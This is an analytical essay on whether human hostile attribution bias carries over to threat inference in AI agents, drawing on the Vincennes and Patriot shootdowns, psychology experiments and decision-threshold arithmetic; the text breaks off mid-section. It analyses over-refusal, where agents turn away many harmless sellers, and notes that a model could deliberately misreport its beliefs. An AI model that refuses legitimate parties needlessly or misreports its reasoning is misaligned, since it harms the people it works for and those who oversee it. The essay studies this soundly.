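# How far human hostile attribution is a guide to threat inference in AI agents

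## Hostile attribution, threat inference and the two opposing arguments

Hostile attribution bias is a tendency to read hostile intent into another person's act when the evidence is ambiguous or points to a harmless cause. Psychologists first described it in aggressive boys around 1980, and later studies reported it in adults and in many countries. AI agents now make similar judgements when they sort fraudulent payments from honest ones or decide whether a request hides an attack. Whether to expect the same error from them depends on what causes it in people and whether those causes, or equivalent ones, exist in AI agents.

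Two military accidents show how people and software can each contribute to a mistaken threat judgment. In 1988 the crew of an American warship misread correct computer data and shot down an airliner. In 2003 an American missile crew trusted an incorrect computer classification and shot down an allied aircraft. The official inquiries do not support blaming the first accident only on human error and the second only on machine error.

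### The Vincennes and the Patriot

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the southern Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled Airbus flight to Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas. Military aircraft also used the airfield. The ship fired two missiles at the airliner and killed everyone aboard, 290 people by the count in Time's *Blaming men not machines*. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry, the Department of Defense's *Formal investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988), reconstructed events from the ship's recordings. About seven minutes passed between the first radar contact and the decision to fire.

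The ship's Aegis combat system, a network of radar, computers and displays, tracked the airliner correctly throughout. The aircraft climbed steadily inside its assigned air route, and its transponder sent a civilian code. But the operator checking transponder signals had left his equipment pointed at the airfield, where a military aircraft on the ground may have answered. He saw a code that the ship associated with Iranian F-14 fighters and announced that the aircraft was an F-14. Later, the sailor coordinating tactical information began to call out, and eventually shout, that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The recordings show that it was at 12,950 feet and climbing when the ship fired its first missile, though several of the crew remembered it being at 6,000 to 8,000 feet.

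Because the tapes and the testimony disagreed sharply, Fogarty called in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist. On their advice, he concluded that stress had probably played a large part and that the coordinator, once convinced the aircraft was an F-14, seemed to have distorted the data in "an unconscious attempt to make available evidence fit a preconceived scenario". The inquiry called this "scenario fulfillment". Fogarty also allowed that the coordinator may have swapped range and altitude on his read-out, or called out ranges that others took for altitudes. The large screens in front of the captain did not help, because they could not show altitude.

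Much of what pushed the crew towards firing involved no misreading. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend, and F-14s had recently moved to Bandar Abbas. After an earlier attack on another American ship, the Stark, commanders had received revised rules making clear that they need not wait to be shot at. The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought that without the F-14 report the contact would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile" and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. General George Crist of Central Command thought that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged the same aircraft to be no threat, but partly because of how it would pass his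 own ship, which was therefore at less risk if he was wrong.

On 22 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry's findings. Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and lack of reply to a friend-or-foe signal. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar, covered the many types worldwide, and the board considered the criteria far too loose for the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent, so the computer displayed it to the Patriot crew as an incoming missile. The aircraft did not answer the friend-or-foe signal, and the Patriot crew, with about a minute to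 decide, fired.

People and organisations had prepared badly for that minute. The Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the training focused on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The aircraft's friend-or-foe transponder had most likely lost power without a cockpit warning. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second friend-or-foe mode that all coalition aircraft used, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

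The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined Patriot's record in the whole campaign and found that the system was poorly matched to its surroundings. A largely automatic protocol, run by operators who trust the software, suits a heavy missile attack. But in Iraq, Patriot engaged enemy ballistic missiles nine times, amid some 41,000 coalition sorties. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18% of Patriot engagements, or two mistaken engagements out of eleven. The other victim was a US Navy F-18. The think tank CNAS (2017) attributed the two incidents to "a complex mix of human and machine failures".

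The British board did not list emotion among the contributory factors. The crew believed that a missile was coming at them, so fear may have played some part, but the computer had applied the wrong label before any of them saw it. Still, the case is a limited guide to AI, because engineers wrote Patriot's criteria by hand and the system learned none of them. Two accidents are also too few to show a bias, which is a tendency in one direction over many judgements.

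### One ambiguous provocation

An ambiguous provocation is an act that harms or frustrates someone and could have been deliberate or accidental, such as one boy spilling milk in another's lap at lunch. If the second boy decides on this evidence alone that the first meant it, he has made a hostile attribution. One such judgement may be a fair guess, but a boy who repeatedly judges this way, including when the signs point to an accident, has hostile attribution bias.

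Much of the field grew from early work by the psychologist Kenneth Dodge, published as *Social cognition and children's aggressive behavior* (1980). He looks back on it in *Children's Defensive Mindset* (2024). Dodge told stories like the one about the milk to boys aged 7 to 12, half of whom teachers and classmates considered chronically aggressive, and asked why the other child had done it. The aggressive boys gave a hostile explanation 25% of the time and the others 17%. Also in 1980, the psychologists Nasby, Hayden and DePaulo coined the term "hostile attribution bias".

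Dodge also staged a provocation. Each boy worked on a puzzle for a prize, took a break, and then heard over an intercom a recording that he took to be a rival entering his room. In one version the rival announced that he would wreck the boy's puzzle, in another he tried to help and dropped it, and in a third he gave no reason before the crash. Dodge then left the boy alone with the rival's puzzle and filmed him. When the rival had been openly malicious, 47% of the aggressive boys and 40% of the others retaliated. When he had tried to help, nobody did. When he had given no reason, the rates were 20% and 7%. The groups therefore differed most when the rival's intent was unclear, but Dodge measured retaliation here, so the attribution behind it is an inference.

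This definition does not include anger. Dodge treats hostile attribution as one component of a wider pattern, the "defensive mindset", and lists bodily arousal and rage as a separate component. He traces the pattern to early experience, above all to physical abuse, harsh parenting and rejection by other children.

### Intent, threat and the kinds of agent in question

Intent attribution is a judgement about why another party acted. Threat inference is broader. It is an agent's estimate that another party or event will harm it or its goals, whether or not anyone intends harm. The officers on the Vincennes did both, since they believed a pilot meant to attack them. Patriot's computer made only a threat inference, because it sorted flight paths and did not judge motives.

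The distinction matters because an agent could judge motives charitably but be quick to infer threats, or the reverse. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, asked a language model, a program trained to predict text, to explain why an employee had reported colleagues' misconduct or kept quiet about it. The model named a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues in at most 1% of its answers, compared with 8.5 to 16.3% of people's answers. That is good evidence against a hostile bias in how this model attributes intent, at least for this kind of story. But the employee posed no danger to the model or to any task it was doing, so the result doesn't show how the model would treat a suspicious instruction while working. Equally, a system can block too many harmless requests without holding any view of the people who sent them.

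The error would take a different form in each of three kinds of AI agent. Language-model agents are text-predicting models that developers have trained further and connected to tools so that they can read mail, run code or negotiate. Researchers can ask them about someone's motives, though their answers may not match what they then do. Reinforcement-learning agents learn their behaviour by trial and error from a numerical reward. They may have no concept of intent, in which case researchers can only observe whether they attack or avoid others who approach them ambiguously. Classifiers give a case a label or a score, and a person or another program acts on it. The error can lie in the score or in the decision threshold, which is the probability of hostility above which the person or program acts.

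### The two arguments

The argument from missing causes runs as follows.

1. Anger, arousal, threatened self-esteem and evolved error management produce hostile attribution bias in people.
2. AI agents have none of these.
3. Therefore AI agents will not show the bias.

Part of the opening premise rests on error management theory, according to which natural selection favoured judgements that err in the less harmful direction. An animal that flees from a harmless rustle loses a little time, but one that ignores a predator may die.

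The argument from costs and experience runs as follows.

1. Unequal error costs and skewed experience are enough to make an agent treat ambiguous acts as hostile too often.
2. Learned agents can have both.
3. Therefore AI agents can show the bias.

An agent can mistake a harmless act for a hostile one (a false alarm) or a hostile act for a harmless one (a miss). If developers penalise misses far more heavily than false alarms, training will favour an agent that accepts many false alarms to avoid one miss. The agent's experience can also be skewed if its training examples contain more hostility than the world in which it later works. Its own choices can skew its experience too, because an agent that refuses to deal with anyone it suspects will rarely find out that it was wrong.

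An episode from Dodge's clinical work fits both accounts of the human bias. A 12-year-old psychiatric patient called Rocky felt a tap on the shoulder from behind, spun round and punched his therapist, Dodge. Then he recognised him and apologised: "You can't be too careful around here." The punch came too fast for reflection, as one would expect if arousal caused it. The apology fits the account based on costs and experience. Rocky thought being caught off guard was worse than hitting a friend, and his past had taught him to expect the worst. A single case cannot show which cause mattered, or whether either would have been enough alone.

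### Necessary causes and sufficient causes

The argument from missing causes is invalid as it stands. Its premises are that any of the four causes leads to the bias and that AI agents have none of them. But an effect can have other causes, as when a house with sound wiring burns down. The conclusion that AI agents lack the bias follows only if the bias never occurs without at least one of the four. This is a much stronger claim than that the four produce the bias in people, and the usual experiments cannot establish it. For example, Dodge and Somberg, in *Hostile attributional biases among aggressive boys are exacerbated under conditions of threats*, tested 65 boys in relaxed and in threatening conditions and found that threat made the bias worse. A bias may well remain, however, when something that makes it worse is removed.

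The argument from costs and experience requires only that the causes it names be sufficient to produce the bias, even if something else produces it in people. Anger could account for every hostile attribution that a child ever made, and a fraud classifier with lopsided penalties might still flag too many honest customers. But this supports only the weaker conclusion that AI agents *can* show the bias. They might hardly ever do so, and the argument does not establish how large the bias would be. Frequent threat inference is also a bias only if it happens too often, and an agent may be right to be cautious when missing a threat would be very harmful.

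Different evidence would therefore count against each argument. One clear case of the bias in a system with none of the four causes would refute the claim of necessity. Even many unbiased AI systems would not refute the claim of sufficiency, unless those systems had learned from unequal penalties for errors and skewed experience.

Both arguments draw on error management, and much of the dispute depends on it. AI agents did not evolve, so they lack the history that the theory describes. But that history matters only because it led human judgement to treat some errors as worse than others, and a developer can quickly do the same by setting the penalties in training. If that is right, AI agents may well share this cause of human bias, even though they did not acquire it through evolution. It is harder to find a similar substitute for anger and self-esteem.

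### Who has argued what

The roboticist Ronald Arkin gives the best-known version of the case from missing causes in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. He offers six reasons why future military robots might respect the laws of war better than soldiers do. One is that designers can leave out the emotions that cloud soldiers' judgement or produce anger and frustration. Another is that robots can avoid scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress distort or neglect contradictory information, as he says happened aboard the USS Vincennes.

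His evidence on anger comes from a US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report mistreating noncombatants. This finding is more about cruelty than about misreading threats, because a soldier who mistreats a civilian may know that the civilian is harmless.

His case is stronger on scenario fulfilment, since a program reading altitude from the Vincennes's own track data would not have reported a descent. Fogarty wrote that a captain who relied only on the combat system's data might not have fired. But how a program would have responded to an unidentified aircraft that was closing on the ship and ignoring its warnings depends on its decision threshold and its prior, the probability of hostility it assumed before the aircraft appeared. A high enough prior can outweigh contrary evidence even when stress plays no part.

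The first reason on Arkin's list is that robots need not protect themselves, so they can hold fire when they are unsure of a target, and a commander can sacrifice them if necessary. The argument depends on the consequences of error rather than the absence of emotion. Missing a threat does less harm when the robot is expendable, so it can wait. But when a robot guards a convoy or a town, waiting can endanger what it protects, however calm the robot is. The Patriot battery was in this position, since its main task was to protect ground troops from missiles.

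Arkin's wording is also more careful than the argument people tend to draw from it. He writes that robots "can be designed without emotions" and "need not" suffer from scenario fulfilment. Both are claims about what engineers could achieve, so they are compatible with other robots, built with less care, seeing threats everywhere. He also doesn't assume that robots will always lack emotion. Another of his papers is titled *Moral Emotions for Robots*, and he lists "affective processing" among the research problems for machines that must adapt their own ethical constraints.

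The argument from costs and experience is easier to find in parts than in full. On experience, Dodge argues that a hostile home or playground teaches a child to expect hostility, and that the child's own aggression then helps to confirm the expectation. The two Patriot inquiries make roughly the same point about an engineered system. The British board objected to criteria that covered missiles from all over the world when the threat came from Iraq, and the Defense Science Board objected to using a protocol for mass attack when the sky was full of friendly aircraft. Neither board was writing about hostile attribution, and both could trace the fault to rules that people had chosen. A learned agent may have no such rule to find, because training on the wrong mix of cases could produce equally broad criteria that nobody wrote down.

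## When suspicion is a bias and when it is justified

An agent that turns away many harmless people may falsely believe that they are dangerous. Or it may know that nearly all of them are harmless, but turn them away because letting in a dangerous one would be ruinous. Its behaviour looks the same in both cases. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, give definitions that distinguish them. They wrote about evolved human judgement, but their definitions and mathematics apply to any agent that chooses under uncertainty.

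### Biased choices and biased beliefs

McKay and Efferson distinguish biases in behaviour from biases in cognition, and divide each into a "trivial" and an "interesting" form.

A trivial behavioural bias is any tendency to do one thing more often than another, such as trusting four strangers out of five. An interesting behavioural bias, or choice bias, is a tendency to make one kind of error more often than the other over many decisions. An agent with more false alarms than misses has a choice bias towards suspicion.

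A trivial cognitive bias is any belief that gives some possibilities more weight than others. Everyone has these, since even doubting an absurd possibility counts as one. An interesting cognitive bias, or belief bias, is a systematic departure from the beliefs of a Bayesian, an ideal reasoner who starts with a prior and revises it by the rules of probability as evidence comes in. The Bayesian has only the information that the agent has, so a belief can be false without being biased. Gigerenzer warns of a "bias bias", a tendency to see biases where there are none, for instance by mistaking random error for systematic error.

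The trivial and interesting forms of bias can point in opposite directions. In McKay and Efferson's example, George Clooney in a singles bar may approach most of the women he meets and still, because he is so charming, miss more opportunities than he gets rejections. Although he usually approaches, most of his errors are failures to approach. Similarly, the share of people an agent suspects is a poor guide to whether it suspects too many.

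Hostile attribution bias is a bias in what someone believes another person meant, but much of the evidence for it consists of choices. In Dodge's staged accident, aggressive boys retaliated more often than the others when the rival's motive was unclear. They may have been surer that he acted on purpose, or they may have been just as unsure but minded more about letting a possible insult pass.

Theorists have also conflated believing something with acting as if it were true. *The Paranoid Optimist* (Haselton and Nettle, 2006), a leading statement of error management theory, treats adopting a belief as behaving or reasoning as if it were true. McKay and Efferson object that a man who is nearly certain a woman will reject him may still approach her because rejection would do him little harm, so he behaves as if she were interested without believing it.

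### The probability at which suspicion pays

Costs enter through a simple rule. Let p be the probability that the other party is hostile, and let a miss cost z times as much as a false alarm. Take the cost of one false alarm as the unit. If the agent treats the other party as hostile, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is 1 − p. If it treats the other party as harmless, it is wrong with probability p and pays z each time, so its expected cost is pz. Suspicion is cheaper when

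1 − p < pz, which rearranges to p > 1/(1 + z).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general form of the rule for machine classifiers, which is to predict the class with the lowest expected cost. The cost of an error here includes what the agent gives up. For example, someone who wrongly snubs a friendly stranger ends up in a quarrel and also loses the friendship.

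If a miss does z times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for suspicion is 1/(1 + z). It is 50% when the two errors are equally harmful, 33% when a miss is twice as harmful, 20% at four times, 10% at nine times and about 4.8% at twenty times. The threshold falls fastest when z is small. Doubling z from 1 to 2 lowers it by 17 percentage points, while doubling z from 20 to 40 lowers it by little more than two. A moderate difference in harm is therefore enough to make an agent much more suspicious.

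Real agents do not always pick the better option, so in McKay and Efferson's model the probability of choosing an option rises smoothly with its advantage over the other. At the level of noise they use for illustration, an agent takes the suspicious option at least 90% of the time once its belief that there is a threat reaches about 87% if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, 35% if a miss is four times as bad, and 8% if it is twenty times as bad. These thresholds are higher than they would be without noise, but they follow a curve of the same shape.

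The rule can produce behaviour that looks absurd. If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1%. If 2% of the people an agent meets are hostile and it can't tell which ones, it will treat everyone as hostile. It will be wrong in 98% of cases, even though its estimate of that proportion is exactly right.

Accuracy is therefore a bad test of whether an agent is too suspicious. In an experiment described by Lynn and Barrett (2014) in *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory*, people judged whether faces were angry and won or lost points on each of 178 trials. For 67 of the participants, missing an angry face lost more points than wrongly judging a face to be angry. Within this group, people who were more inclined to see anger gave fewer correct answers but earned more points.

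### Three agents that refuse the same sellers

Suppose an AI agent buys parts for a company from sellers it has never met. Two per cent of the sellers are hostile, meaning they intend to take the money and send nothing. One warning sign is a demand for full payment in advance, which 90% of the hostile sellers and 20% of the harmless ones make.

Out of 1,000 sellers, 20 are hostile, and 18 of those demand payment in advance. The other 980 are harmless, but 196 of them make the same demand. The agent therefore meets 214 sellers who show this warning sign, and the correct probability that any one of them is hostile is 18/214, or about 8.4%. The sign more than quadruples the probability from its starting value of 2%, but a seller who shows it is still very likely to be harmless.

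Three different agents could refuse such a seller. The *high-stakes agent* correctly estimates an 8.4% probability that the seller is hostile. Its threshold for refusing is only 4.8%, because being cheated costs its company twenty times as much as losing an honest seller. The *wrong-prior agent* has a threshold of 50%, because the two errors cost its company the same. It wrongly assumes that 30% of all sellers are hostile, and the demand for advance payment raises its estimate to 66%. The *misread-sign agent* also has a 50% threshold, for the same reason, and it correctly assumes that 2% of sellers are hostile. But it wrongly believes that only 1% of harmless sellers demand advance payment, so the demand raises its estimate to 65%.

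| | High-stakes agent | Wrong-prior agent | Misread-sign agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm (z) | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Decision threshold | 4.8% | 50% | 50% |
| Probability of hostility before any sign | 2% | 30% | 2% |
| Probability after the sign | 8.4% | 66% | 65% |
| Probability if the sign is absent | 0.3% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Refuses sellers who show the sign | Yes | Yes | Yes |
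| Refuses sellers who do not | No | No | No |

All three agents make the same 198 mistakes per 1,000 sellers. They refuse 196 harmless sellers and deal with two hostile ones. They share a strong choice bias towards suspicion, even though they accept nearly four sellers in five. Only the wrong-prior agent and the misread-sign agent hold a false belief about the sellers.

The mistakes are also worth making in only one of the three cases, the high-stakes one. If each fraud is as bad as losing 20 honest sellers, the high-stakes agent's 196 refusals and two frauds are equivalent to losing 236 honest sellers, whereas dealing with everybody would be equivalent to losing 400. When both errors are equally bad, dealing with everybody would produce 20 mistakes, about a tenth as many as the two misinformed agents make.

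Lynn and Barrett analyse threat detection with three quantities that match these cases: the payoffs, the base rate of threats, and how similar threats and harmless things look. They attribute a perceiver's poor judgement to misestimating one or more of these. Under their formula for the best criterion, an agent should treat someone as hostile when the evidence is more than (1 − prior)/(prior × z) times as likely to come from a hostile party as from a harmless one, where z is how many times worse a missed threat is than a false alarm. A demand for advance payment is 4.5 times as likely to come from a hostile seller as from a harmless one. With the correct prior of 2% and equally bad errors, the threshold is 49, so the demand falls far short. High stakes lower the threshold to 2.45, and a 30% prior lowers it to 2.33, so the demand is enough in either case. The agent that misreads the sign keeps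 the threshold at 49 but believes the demand is 90 times as likely to come from a hostile seller.

The bars for the high-stakes and wrong-prior agents are almost the same height because costs and priors are interchangeable in this formula. An agent with equal costs and a prior of 29% would make the same choices as one with a 2% prior and a z of 20, whatever the evidence. Elkan proved a theorem that applies this to classifiers, showing how to change the proportion of negative examples in the training data to get the decisions that unequal costs call for.

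McKay and Efferson conclude that behaviour alone cannot reveal which belief, if any, lies behind a choice bias. In an extended version of their model, the agent is also unsure whether the unequal costs apply at all. It can then become more suspicious if it believes that the imbalance is larger, that the imbalance is more likely to apply, or that hostility is more likely. Endless combinations of these beliefs produce the same result, including some in which one belief is wrong in a direction that reduces suspicion. Suppose an agent believes that only 1% of sellers are hostile, half the true figure, and that a miss costs thirty times as much as a false alarm. After the warning sign, it will estimate a 4.3% chance of hostility, which is above its threshold of 3.2%, so it will refuse. An observer might well call the agent paranoid, even though it underestimates how common hostile sellers are.

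The high-stakes agent's suspicion is justified only if its z is right, which depends partly on whose losses count. An honest seller also loses something when the agent refuses to deal with them. If the developer counts only the company's losses, z will be too high, and the agent will refuse too many people even if it estimates the danger perfectly. The fault is then in its goals or its beliefs about losses, not in its beliefs about the people it deals with.

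This exposes a gap in the argument from unequal harms and experience. Unequal harms from the two kinds of mistake are enough to produce a choice bias, as in the case of the high-stakes agent. They produce hostile attribution only if they also distort the agent's belief about the other party. Skewed experience can distort that belief directly, by giving the agent a wrong prior or a wrong idea of what harmless behaviour looks like. The argument from missing causes also leaves unclear whether anger makes a person more certain of another's malice or merely less willing to risk being a victim.

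### Observations that separate the three

The simplest check is to ask each agent for the probability of a threat. After the warning sign, the high-stakes agent should report about 8% and the other two about 65%. Asking before the sign distinguishes those two, because the wrong-prior agent should report 30% and the misread-sign agent 2%.

This works only if agents act on the numbers they report. Capable language models largely do. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three fields, one of which was Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out from the conversation who among them is secretly the enemy. They inferred a model's degree of belief from all but one of its answers about a case, then used it to predict the remaining answer. In the best models, a single stated probability predicted that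 answer over 90% as well as the inferred belief did.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang et al., 2026) sets a stricter test with medical diagnoses. If a model's stated probability sums up everything it knows about a patient, someone who has seen that probability should not be able to predict the patient's true condition any better by also seeing the model's decision. The decision added some information in all 16 combinations of model and task, but for three of the four models it reduced the prediction error by only about 5 or 6% on average, compared with 15% for Llama 4 Scout. No test of this kind can rule out that a sophisticated model is deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

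Models are much worse at reporting how they weigh different errors. In another set of experiments on medical decisions, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, 2026) asked four models how they weighed missed illnesses against false diagnoses, then worked out the weights that best explained their choices. The models often overstated the ratio. The weights they stated fitted 24% to 60% of their decisions, while the inferred weights fitted 61% to 82%. To find out whether an AI agent is like the high-stakes agent, it is therefore better to ask it for probabilities and infer z from its choices than to ask it for z.

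A second approach is to change the stakes and keep the evidence the same. The high-stakes agent will start dealing with sellers who want advance payment once being cheated costs less than about eleven times as much as losing an honest seller. The other two will start only once being cheated costs about half as much as losing an honest seller. We can infer the probability each agent is acting on from the point at which it switches, without asking for it.

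Smolin and Wilder told models that a miss was 2, 4, 9 or 19 times as bad as a false alarm. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of three models whose probability thresholds they compared, came closest to the thresholds these ratios imply. Weaker models' thresholds also changed with the wording, and were often higher when the researchers presented the same decision as a bet.

The method assumes that changing the stakes does not change the belief. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) found in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* that this assumption fails in six small models. They first asked the models for a probability, then gave them the same evidence in a fresh conversation with costs attached. When the models answered directly, their stated probabilities shifted by 16 to 24 percentage points more than random variation would explain. Between a quarter and half of their decisions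 also contradicted the probability they had just stated. The measure counts shifts in either direction, so it shows that costs can change a belief that should not depend on them, but not that costly misses made the models more fearful. Further training on the models' own initial probabilities reduced both the shifts and the contradictions.

Lynn and Barrett note that people adapt more easily to a changed base rate than to changed payoffs. Someone who stays suspicious after the stakes fall may therefore have an accurate belief about how common threats are but be slow to adjust to the new payoffs.

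Penalizing the two errors equally will expose a false belief only if that belief leads to a different choice from the correct one. McKay and Efferson illustrate this with an experiment in which people searching for fruit and other resources on a computer predicted that finds would come in streaks, although the sequence was as random as coin tosses. Both kinds of mistake carried the same penalty, but no way of guessing a coin toss does better than any other, so even a perfect Bayesian could have bet on streaks. A better design would alternate between finds and failures more often than chance, so that anyone who bet on streaks would lose. The seller example meets this requirement because, with equal penalties, an agent that refuses sellers who want advance payment makes ten times as many mistakes as one that ignores the demand.

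Changing the evidence distinguishes the wrong-prior agent from the misread-sign agent. Suppose a seller does not ask for advance payment but has a newly opened account, a sign also present in 90% of hostile sellers and 20% of harmless ones. If both agents know these figures, the wrong-prior agent will again estimate a 66% chance that the seller is hostile and refuse to deal. The misread-sign agent will estimate 8.4% and deal, because it misreads only the demand for payment.

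An experimenter can also supply the prior. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment as patient evidence evolves* (2026) describes an experiment that gave language models an earlier risk estimate of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, kept the patient's current record fixed, and measured how far the models' new estimates moved. Some movement is correct, since a Bayesian buyer who hears that 10% of sellers are hostile should report 33% after the demand for advance payment, and one who hears 50% should report 82%. If someone tells the wrong-prior agent that the true rate is 2%, its estimate should drop to 8.4%, while the misread-sign agent's should stay at 65%. However, in the experiments on medical weights, giving models an explicit probability also changed the costs that their choices implied.

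Psychologists have drawn a similar distinction between priors and evidence in people. *Under Threat, Weaker Evidence Is Required to Reach Undesirable Conclusions* reports an experiment in which participants judged whether they were visiting a desirable or an undesirable factory. The analysis modelled each judgement as a gradual build-up of evidence towards one answer or the other. Threat could have moved the starting point, which resembles a changed prior, or given each piece of bad news more weight, which resembles misreading a sign. Evidence built up faster towards the undesirable answer under threat, which indicates that, at least in this task, threat made people give more weight to bad news.

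### An agent that faces mostly attackers

Suppose the buying agent moves to a market where 80% of sellers are hostile, and the warning sign is as reliable as before. A seller who demands advance payment now has a 95% probability of being hostile, and one who does not still has a 33% probability. If the agent knows all this and the two errors are equally bad for it, it will refuse 760 of every 1,000 sellers. It will wrongly refuse 40 harmless sellers and wrongly accept 80 hostile ones, so its errors lean towards trust, even though refusing so many sellers may look paranoid. If being cheated is twenty times as bad as refusing a harmless seller, the agent should refuse everybody, because even 33% is far above the threshold for refusal. It then has a choice bias towards suspicion, with 200 false alarms and no misses, but no belief bias.

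This case complicates the usual description of hostile attribution bias. An agent in this market is right to read hostile intent into acts that are ambiguous in themselves. The description identifies a bias only if "the evidence" includes what the agent knows about the people around it, as well as the act itself. Dodge's stories about spilled milk leave out this background, so each boy had to supply it from his own experience. A boy whose classmates really do spill milk on purpose could give a hostile explanation more often than other boys without reasoning any worse.

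McKay and Efferson raise the same doubt about studies in which men and women watch the same conversation and the men see more sexual interest in the woman. The two groups may have started with different priors, each justified by past experience, so their disagreement need not mean that either group is biased, even though both saw the same evidence. McKay and Efferson do not claim this is what happened, and they note convincing evidence against a related explanation. They suggest that if both groups kept watching the same evidence for long enough, their beliefs might converge.

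Extreme suspicion can also be a sensible response to poor perception. Lynn and Barrett show that an agent which is bad at telling threats from harmless things should be more strongly biased toward whichever response is favoured by the base rates and the consequences of each kind of error. Their participants did this to some degree. In the market of attackers, a buyer that could not read the warning sign at all should refuse everyone, even if both kinds of error were equally bad, because four sellers in five are hostile. An observer might mistake such an agent's suspicion for a second fault, separate from its poor perception.

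Suspicion can be a bias even where attackers are common. The agent's estimate ought to fall from 95% to 33% when the warning sign is absent. If it stays at 95%, the agent has a belief bias, even though it will usually be right that a seller is hostile. The crew of the Vincennes had good reasons to expect an attack, which could justify a high prior but not a report that a climbing aircraft was descending.

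### An agent that moves to a peaceful setting

Finally, suppose the agent that learned among attackers is moved to the market where 2% of sellers are hostile. When the first seller asks for advance payment, the agent estimates a 95% chance of hostility, while the correct figure is 8.4%. This estimate is badly wrong, but whether it is also biased depends on what the agent has had a chance to learn. If it has had no evidence of the move, a Bayesian with the same experience would make the same estimate, so the agent has no belief bias. If a source it should trust has told it in its instructions that 2% of sellers in this market are hostile, it has a belief bias from the first seller onwards.

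Without such instructions, the agent must infer from experience that it has moved. For simplicity, we can assume that it learns the truth about every seller, including those it refuses. In the old market, the chance of meeting ten harmless sellers in a row was about one in ten million. After such a run, an agent that had initially allowed even a one-in-a-thousand chance that its surroundings had changed should be nearly certain that they had.

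But a Bayesian agent that assumed markets never change would learn far more slowly. If it had met 100 sellers in the old market and pooled the new ones with them, it would need to meet about 875 more before its estimate of the base rate fell to 10%. Both agents follow the rules of probability, and McKay and Efferson's definition does not specify which is the standard. The point at which lingering suspicion becomes a bias therefore depends on how much change a reasonable agent should expect.

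It is harder to say whether a classifier that stops learning after deployment is biased. If it never receives the outcomes of its judgements, its prior is out of date, but it ignores no information it has. If it receives them but cannot use them, the gap between its beliefs and a Bayesian's grows with every case. By the definition, that is a belief bias, though its cause is an inability to learn.

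The people who move such a system may be better able than the system to detect the problem. Patriot's computer used worldwide criteria and could not determine that the only enemy missiles it faced were Iraq's. But the Army knew where it had sent the battery and what weapons Iraq was likely to have.

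## Anger and arousal

Anger is the first cause considered in the argument from missing causes, and probably the one most people would name. To produce hostile attribution, and not just quicker retaliation, anger has to change what someone believes about another person's motive. In the useful experiments, researchers therefore make some participants angry, leave others calm, and ask both groups why a third person acted as he did.

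### Experiments that make people angry

Keltner, Ellsworth and Edwards (1993) compared angry and sad people in *Beyond simple pessimism*. Sad participants thought events with situational causes, such as bad weather, were more likely than angry participants did, while angry participants thought events caused by people were more likely. When the researchers described an ambiguous event, sad participants held circumstances more responsible than angry participants did. Both emotions are unpleasant, so a bad mood alone cannot explain the difference. Many psychologists explain it by the judgements that come with each emotion, with anger involving certainty about what happened and who did it, and sadness and fear involving uncertainty.

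Blaming a person does not require attributing hostile intent to him, since a careless driver is responsible for a crash he did not intend. Comparing angry people with sad people also leaves open whether anger increased blame or sadness reduced it. In an experiment in Bodenhausen's *Negative affect and social perception*, angry participants made more stereotyped judgements of others than sad participants, who did not differ from people in a neutral mood. Anger, rather than sadness, shifted judgement in that experiment, but the judgements were not about motives.

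Fearful people are pessimistic about future risks, but angry people are optimistic about them. Anger may therefore make someone quicker to see intent but slower to see danger. If so, an agent without anger would not necessarily infer fewer threats.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) come closer to a direct test in *Effects of anger and trigger identity on triggered displaced aggression*. They asked 24 students to write about a recent experience that made them angry, and 23 to write about a product description or the meaning of a word. On a scale from 1 to 7, average anger rose from 1.58 to 3.71 among the students who recalled an angry experience and barely changed among the others. Everyone then read six ambiguous situations and rated how likely various explanations were. The angry students rated hostile explanations as more likely, and the difference between the groups accounted for about a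 quarter of the variation in those ratings. The angry students did not report a significantly stronger wish to be aggressive, so anger seems to have affected their beliefs more than their intentions.

This experiment does not separate the effect of anger from the effect of having a fresh example of bad behaviour in mind, because writing about being wronged produces both. The example alone might raise a person's estimate of how often people mean harm. This matters for AI because a system with no anger could pick up a similar example from its instructions or from earlier in a conversation. A further group that recalled a hostile act without getting angry would have separated the two effects.

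In their next experiment, Liu and colleagues provoked 38 of 85 students directly instead of asking them to remember a provocation. Each student solved a problem and received feedback over a computer from an assistant, A, who either gave an above-average mark or wrote that the answer was groundless and that he had expected better people. The student then did another task for a different assistant, B, who gave either acceptable marks or poor ones with a curt comment, and rated B's hostility on a scale from 5 to 35.

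| Average hostility attributed to B | B gave acceptable marks | B gave poor marks |
|---|---|---|
| A gave a neutral assessment | 9.8 | 10.8 |
| A insulted the student | 11.4 | 21.1 |

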